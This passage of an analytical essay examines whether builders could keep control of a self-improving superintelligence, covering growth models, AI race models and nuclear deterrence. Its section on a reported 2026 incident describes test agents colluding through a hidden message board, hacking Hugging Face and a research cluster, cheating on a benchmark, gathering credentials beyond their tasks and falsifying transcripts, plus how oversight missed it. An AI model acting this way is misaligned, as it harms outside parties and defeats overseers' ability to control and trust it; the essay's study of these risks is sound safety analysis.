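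Other optimists expect AI to help with the checking. Aschenbrenner hoped that AI systems of roughly human ability could take over much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and help align their more capable successors. The labour available for safety would then grow along with the labour available for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say that AI systems will have to improve the safeguards on a research loop, because the systems being guarded will keep changing, and that AIs could inspect each other's code. Thorough human review would be the last line of defence, though it would slow the machines to human speed.

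The problem with this plan is that a misaligned AI researcher would be working on how to fix its own misalignment. People can catch some kinds of bad work, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as is often true of mathematical proofs. But if an AI researcher claims that its method will still work on a system ten times as capable, nobody can check the claim until that system exists.

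### How fast the research loop could run

The amount of time people have for all this depends on the speed of the loop. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out the conditions under which growth would become explosive. Many existing models assume that the rate at which AI improves depends on how good it already is:

growth of *A* per unit of time = *k* × *A*ᵐ

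Here *A* is a measure of AI capability and *k* is a constant. If *m* is 1, growth is exponential, and capability doubles at regular intervals. If *m* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The date is only the latest by which the model must stop fitting reality.

In recent work, *A* often stands for efficiency, so that a higher *A* means more AI researchers running on the same chips. On that reading,

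*m* = 1 + λ − β.

λ, which is at most 1, measures how much additional researchers help, given that they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *m* is 1.2 and growth explodes. If the values are swapped, *m* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Whether growth explodes can therefore depend on a modest difference between two quantities that nobody can measure precisely. Ord also points out that this models an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer.

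Ord's main objection to such models is that they treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in steps. Each AI system has to help design and train its successor before the successor can start on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an example by Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also doubles the AI's speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. But if every generation takes at least, say, a week, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation.

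Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over from human researchers, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate for a while, and finally level off.

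David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" relies on similar obstacles. Ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical limits slow progress. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in fields such as chess. Ord cautions against relying too heavily on chess, because the usual ratings are logarithmic. The same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

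Even if Thorstad is right about explosions, the loop may not be safe. Ord stresses that a steady tenfold speed-up, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues use, would be dangerous even without an explosion. Suppose that people need three months to notice a fault in their AI systems, understand it and fix it. With a tenfold speed-up, AI would advance in that time as far as it would have in two and a half years at the old pace. If each generation took a month, the faulty systems would have helped to produce three more generations. Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between one model and the next would also deprive society of the chance to learn from systems that are only moderately dangerous.

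Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, a few early measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Ord shows that AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without its growth ever heading for infinity, though many people would conclude from those figures that it was running away. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

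### Fast enough to dominate, too fast to control

Katzke and Futerman describe a trap in which a state needs very fast growth to gain a decisive lead, but control is hardest during such growth. Methods that work on one system may fail on a system many times as capable, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman concede that one state could in theory pull away gradually, but they think this unlikely, partly because the states falling behind would have time to spy or attack.

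So a government shouldn't settle on one value of *p* and estimate the prize separately. Suppose it considers a slow future and a fast future equally likely. In the slow one, it has a 90% chance of keeping control but never gains a strategic monopoly. In the fast one, it would gain a monopoly if it kept control, but has only a 30% chance of doing so. Its overall *p* is 0.6, but its chance of gaining a monopoly and keeping control is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while its chance of losing control is 0.4. On these invented figures, other states would have more to fear from the government losing control than from it gaining a monopoly.

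Ord's steady speed-up may be a middle case. If progress were ten times faster, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be five years of progress. That might be enough for the leader to dominate even without an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if people can keep control of AI at that pace, but I know of no good evidence on whether they can.

### The stages that nobody can rehearse

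Hendrycks and colleagues say that if people start the loop at full throttle, "losing control is highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. They give no probability and report no experiment, so the claim is a judgement based on the two weaknesses described earlier, unreliable safeguards and the danger of full-scale tests. It also applies only to a loop run at full speed with existing safeguards. A builder could change both conditions by running the loop slowly, letting people review each step, and waiting for better methods.

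Simple arithmetic shows why the judgement is reasonable and where an optimist could dispute it. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on its developers' control intact to the next, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance for fifty is about 8%. If instead each generation helps to improve the safeguards, so that the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves at every handover, the chance of never failing stays at about 90%, however many generations follow.

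The optimist and the pessimist could therefore agree about today's systems and still disagree completely about the loop, because they differ over whether safeguards would improve faster than the systems they guard. The sum treats every failure as permanent. That is too pessimistic for the early stages, when people could still switch off a bad system and try again, but it may be about right for the late ones.

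### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with the ExploitGym benchmark and had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack that took over some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says an unreleased research model drove most of this.

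METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

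Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The investigation is also a small example of people using AI to help oversee AI, and critics of that approach would predict this unreliability.

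The incident supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody chose. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but did it anyway. Others dropped their tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group, which looks much like the resource-gathering that theorists predicted. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

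Oversight failed for a long time. The first message between agents dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

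Some evidence also supports the optimists. People did regain control, and OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some training. The agents conspired clumsily, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Investigators could read their reasoning and reconstruct much of what they had been trying to do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, and detection isn't enough by itself, since the warnings in May were ignored. Still, a builder that used all its safeguards would presumably do better than one that had turned some of them down.

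The incident is stronger evidence for the pessimistic argument's claim about motive than for its claim about opportunity. It shows that a serious developer can train agents to do things it never wanted, on a large scale and without noticing, but it doesn't show that careful oversight would have failed. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

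### How far evidence from present systems carries

Some of what saved OpenAI in July might not help against a superintelligence. The agents wrote out their reasoning in words that people could mostly follow, but a more capable system might conceal its reasoning or think in a form that nobody could read. The agents also still depended on computers that OpenAI could shut down. Most importantly, they weren't good enough at hiding what they were doing. If a system can hide its misbehavior well, a clean record is little evidence that it is safe.

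Present systems could also lead us to overestimate the danger. OpenAI gave its agents many impossible tasks, rewarded persistence and reduced its safeguards, and few people would run a superintelligence that way on purpose. Some of the agents' worst decisions look like stupidity, and a cleverer system might have realised that the scoring program made no extra check, or that its developers would rather it gave up. A superintelligence might also be built on quite different principles, as LeCun expects, and have different faults.

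Measures of capability are also an imperfect guide to what an AI system can do beyond the tasks they test. METR's widely used "time horizon" is based on how long humans take to do the tasks that a system can complete reliably. Ord points out that a system could score infinity on such a measure by never making a mistake on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Much recent progress also comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and he suggests that performance may level off on other problems. Keeping a superintelligence aligned may be one of those other problems. If so, the loop could advance quickly in coding and mathematics while its safety research lagged behind.

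### What experts estimate

No large survey has asked experts to estimate *p* itself, so we have to rely on answers to similar questions. The 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about the feedback loop. Respondents rated how likely it was that the following argument was "broadly correct": once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose 41–60%, much as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. Across this and two related questions, the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

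Rendall and colleagues report from the same survey that 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The question wasn't limited to superintelligence, and a system can seek power without getting it. The 40% is the share of researchers who held this view, not their average estimate of the risk.

Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams, which gives neither the date of the estimate nor the question he was answering. Estimating *p* from this requires further assumptions. If he thought there was an 80% chance that anyone would ever build superintelligence, and that only an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, his figures would imply a 12.5–25% chance of extinction once it was built. With a 50% chance of superintelligence, the range would be 20–40%. In either case, the chance of losing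 control would be at least as high as the chance of extinction, and higher if people might lose control and survive.

Hendrycks's co-author Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. He also said, Common Dreams reports, that he strongly believes a good outcome is possible, though it would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, by contrast, says there is no risk of superintelligence coming. She and Wang could still agree on *p*, because *p* only applies if somebody builds a superintelligence.

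None of these figures distinguishes a builder that runs the research loop at full speed with today's safeguards from one that stops to check every generation. The argument for a low *p* is fairly strong in the first case and much weaker in the second. A rival trying to estimate *p* would therefore want to know how quickly the builder was moving.

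## How competition between states affects the chance of keeping control

The probability that the builder keeps control, *p*, depends not only on the technology but also on how close the race is and how much each side dreads losing it. A government with no rivals could stop after every generation of AI to check that its safeguards still worked, but one that expected a rival to finish next month would be tempted to save time by skipping the check.

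### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work has built on. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner's safety level therefore plays the same role as *p*.

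A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. These payoffs match the scale used in earlier sections, with 1 − *e* in place of *r*, so a state that puts *r* at 0.1 has an enmity of 0.9.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the best team leads the second-best by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

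*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ *D* / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *D* / *e*, or 1 if *D* / *e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, though they don't spell out these steps. With a lead of 0.2, it gives:

| Enmity (*e*) | Value to the runner-up of the leader's success (1 − *e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
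|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, when the leader's safety is 0.5, the runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying back and just under 0.3 by undercutting, so it stays back. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.36 by staying back and nearly 0.4 by undercutting, so it would cut its precautions and win.

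The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows, and only the enmity differs. We have so far treated *p* and *r* as separate, but in this model a low *r* also lowers *p*. The more a rival fears domination by a controlled superintelligence, the fewer precautions the builder can take while staying ahead, and the more likely it is that nobody will control the system. The enmity that matters in the derivation is the runner-up's, so a builder could make itself safer by making its victory less frightening to the state behind it.

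### How many rivals there are, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the danger when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

again up to a limit of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses

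*s* = *x* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1),

with the same limit. Setting μ at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ / (*n* + 1), or a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

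Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. A team without this information sets its precautions for an average race, but one that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to drop them. When enmity is low and μ is small, however, it can be safer for every team to know the strength of all teams than for each to know only its own.

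Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could plausibly beat the leading American and Chinese companies to AGI. But Rendall and colleagues also worry about the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors must each judge whether a step is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody.

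### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose net performance is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state gives up increases its chance of winning by more.

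The case for keeping states ignorant of each other's capabilities is also weaker when luck helps decide who wins. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart, in which case both feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, or that they are close, in which case both cut more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, where a small lead is enough to win. In other races, two states that can see each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own. A race to superintelligence might well be one of the dangerous cases, since people enter it expecting a small lead to decide the outcome.

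Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A hostile state that is fairly close behind will gamble on one, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more dangerous version of it, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

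There is a little evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because governments have advisers and something to lose, unlike people playing a game in a laboratory.

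In the models so far, each team settles on a level of precaution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the resulting danger is low, but racing forever stops being in their interest if it is high enough. In this model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break from a shared slow pace. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

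Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the danger of racing. In the model, three companies take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much of their computing power each may use to make AI more capable, it takes 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. These figures aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other values to fit them.

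Gan gives two reasons why the companies race. Each wants to win the market, and each bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates. Gan removes these motives one at a time to see how much each contributes, and averages the results for the two possible orders because the order affects the answer. The desire to win explains 65% of the extra danger when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that risk is 25%. A government racing for its survival would presumably care about winning even more than a company does.

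Gan's result depends on safety research making useful progress during a delay. When companies move slowly, that research accumulates, but they are also exposed to dangerous systems for longer. If the research produced nothing useful, delay would only lengthen the exposure. This is the same disagreement about whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they guard, and no model of a race can settle it.

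### Whether a large lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the danger of a close race. He wants the United States to build a lead large enough that it can give up part of it for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he suggests using that time for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion.

The 2013 model partly supports him. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.125, a lead of 0.4 allows 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety. But since the leader's safety is the lead divided by the enmity (*D* / *e*), halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A policy that doubles the lead while convincing the other side that it faces subjugation may gain nothing, because the enmity could double too.

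The lead may not grow as planned either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. Katzke and Futerman think a rival that understands the stakes might hold back from attacking if it believed it could still win, but it would believe that only if the race were close. A lead long enough to allow time for safety work would therefore also alarm other states.

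Leads are also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Suppose that enmity is 0.8 and the leader believes it is 0.4 ahead, but it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.5, thinking its lead is large enough. The runner-up then drops its own safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The leader ends up with a payoff of about 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, when it could have had 0.25 by judging its lead correctly and taking fewer precautions. A government that has considered this possibility may decide never to give up any of its lead for safety.

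Spies could shrink or remove the lead. If theft cuts it from 0.4 to 0.1, the level of safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead falls from 0.5 to 0.125. But leaks may not always make things worse. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. In the 2013 model, two equal teams with any enmity take no precautions, because either could still win by being less careful. The effect of leaks depends on whether a state that knows everything its rival knows can still gain a decisive advantage by using that knowledge more recklessly. With superintelligence it probably could, since one state might start an automated research loop that the other was still checking.

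Even a large, secure and well-measured lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume it will, because in their model the winner gains nothing from a disaster and has no other use for spare time. A real government might use the time to get further ahead, or might not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They note that the government's mass dismissal of probationary staff in early 2025 affected most federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety.

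Each pause also uses up part of a lead, so a government six months ahead can stop for only six months in total before its rival catches up. If its people need three months to find and repair a serious fault, as in the earlier example, they have time to fix two. Aschenbrenner is right that this is better than having no time to fix any. But I don't think it helps much when a research loop might take fifty steps, each of which could go wrong.

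### How much risk a frightened government would accept

The more a government fears a rival, the greater the risk of losing control it will accept. Suppose it believes that if it holds back, a rival will build the system and keep control of it. On the scale from earlier sections, holding back is then worth *r* and going ahead is worth *p*. The government will go ahead whenever *p* is greater than *r*, so it will accept any risk of losing control below 1 − *r*. That limit is 10% if *r* is 0.9 and 50% if *r* is 0.5.

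Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. A government would accept a risk of up to 10% if it thought a world run by its rival was just one tenth worse than a world it ran itself. It would accept more if it also distrusted the rival's engineers. If it puts *r* at 0.9 but expects the rival to lose control half the time, holding back is worth only 0.45, and it will accept a risk of up to 55% of losing control itself. Each side may believe that the system would be safer in its own hands, though at least one of them must be wrong.

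Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1, where a state would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention that case but leave it out of their model. Hendrycks and colleagues call a race between several powers "global Russian roulette". If three powers each ran an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that all three would keep it would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

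They contrast this with the first atomic test, in July 1945. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for the exchange, so the exact figure is best treated as their claim rather than settled history. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the fear, but don't give the figure. They say Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the test.

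Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that officials in a race would be so careful. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, so nobody was about to beat the United States to the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the project had favoured speed over safety partly because of uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Compton's limit would then be a good standard but a poor prediction of the risk officials would accept in a race, because it is what a careful scientist accepted with no close rival.

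The Manhattan Project physicists could calculate the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable limit at three in a million. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence even to within ten percentage points, so a government that took Compton's limit seriously would have to wait until somebody could, possibly for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues want risk tolerance to stay near that limit, but they expect that without coordination the lure of a strategic monopoly may override caution.

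American fear that China is racing for superintelligence may be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought it was in a race for survival. But in the models, states act on what they believe, so a false belief that a hostile rival is close behind reduces safety as much as a true one.

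### What companies and governments did in 2026

So far the evidence comes mostly from companies. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the 2013 model, in which a developer can be careful only when it is well ahead of its rivals.

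Some evidence suggests that AI companies will pause training despite competition. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had incidents too, and its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after further trouble, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

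These pauses cost money, and the companies made them during a fierce commercial race, so competition doesn't always override caution. But the companies paused after something had gone wrong, rather than in response to a forecast that it might. The summer pauses lasted only weeks, and because both companies had to slow down at around the same time, neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. If one company paused alone, before anything had gone wrong and while a rival was gaining, that would be much stronger evidence that caution can override competition.

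In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the aim as giving safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

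That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, because a rule can suit the leading companies and still reduce the danger. The companies' commitments are more telling. Anthropic promised to accept outside evaluators whatever others did, and Altman promised to match it, but evaluators don't slow anyone down, and neither company promised to slow down alone. In Gan's model, slowing down alone would have achieved little, because when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

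President Trump refused to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote his September declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say his administration, like other critics of regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors. On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. Audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety, but in the model, requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on research.

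The US government could impose such a rule on American companies without anyone else's agreement, which no company can do, but it couldn't impose one on China. The main argument it hears against imposing the rule at home is that the United States might then lose to China.

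## What a superintelligence under one nation's control would mean for other states

How much a government should fear losing the race to China or the United States depends on what the winner could do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. According to step 3 of the argument, the builder could decide whether its rivals survived. For the most powerful rivals, this depends on whether the builder could overcome their nuclear weapons, which are the main reason a weak state can refuse a strong one today.

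Nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one, as Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint volume from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't been able to make North Korea stop building its own. Fearon compares conflicts between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one.

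### Dominance below the nuclear level

This auction would continue under what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. Their examples of weapons that could provide it include cyberweapons, next-generation drones and devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear-armed rival could lose a great deal to such weapons and still deter an invasion. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory of secondary importance, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

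Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to make step 3 true for the others, except those that a nuclear ally protects. A builder that could switch off such a country's electricity and defeat its army within a week would decide that country's future without having to disable a nuclear arsenal. It is harder to determine whether step 3 also holds for the nuclear powers, which are the states most able to sabotage a project or start a war over it.

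### What cancelling nuclear deterrence would take

A nuclear state can deter an attack as long as some of its weapons would survive it and reach the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

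An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for this. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *q* the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays only if

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *D*,

which means that *q* must be greater than *D* / (*V* + *D*). If retaliation would be 50 times as bad as winning would be good, *q* must be above 98%. Suppose that the attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers, and has an independent 99% chance with each. The chance that all four succeed is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so it should still hold back.

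Submarines are probably the hardest of these targets. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One that escapes could carry up to 200 warheads. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect a submarine's wake. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. For this to work, the attacker would have to track every submarine at once, despite jamming and decoys that play recordings of submarine noise.

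The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels, but never well enough for a splendid first strike. Fearon relays a suggestion that the powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't follow. But a lake is much easier to search than an ocean, so the submarines would give up some concealment for that protection.

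Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look like an easier problem for AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that searched this data and narrowed down the launchers' locations would reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed to blanket the area. But the attacker would still have to tell real launchers from fake ones across a huge territory and track them all until its missiles landed. The defender can make that harder with netting over roads, dummy trucks or faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

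A missile shield would have to stop hundreds of warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually with less than 30 minutes' warning. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Even a perfect shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into a country the way drugs are smuggled in.

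AI's effect on command systems is the hardest to judge. A cyberattack would have to get into some of the world's best-protected networks, stay hidden and work the first time, because testing it on the real network could look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would probably be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons destroyed the arsenal.

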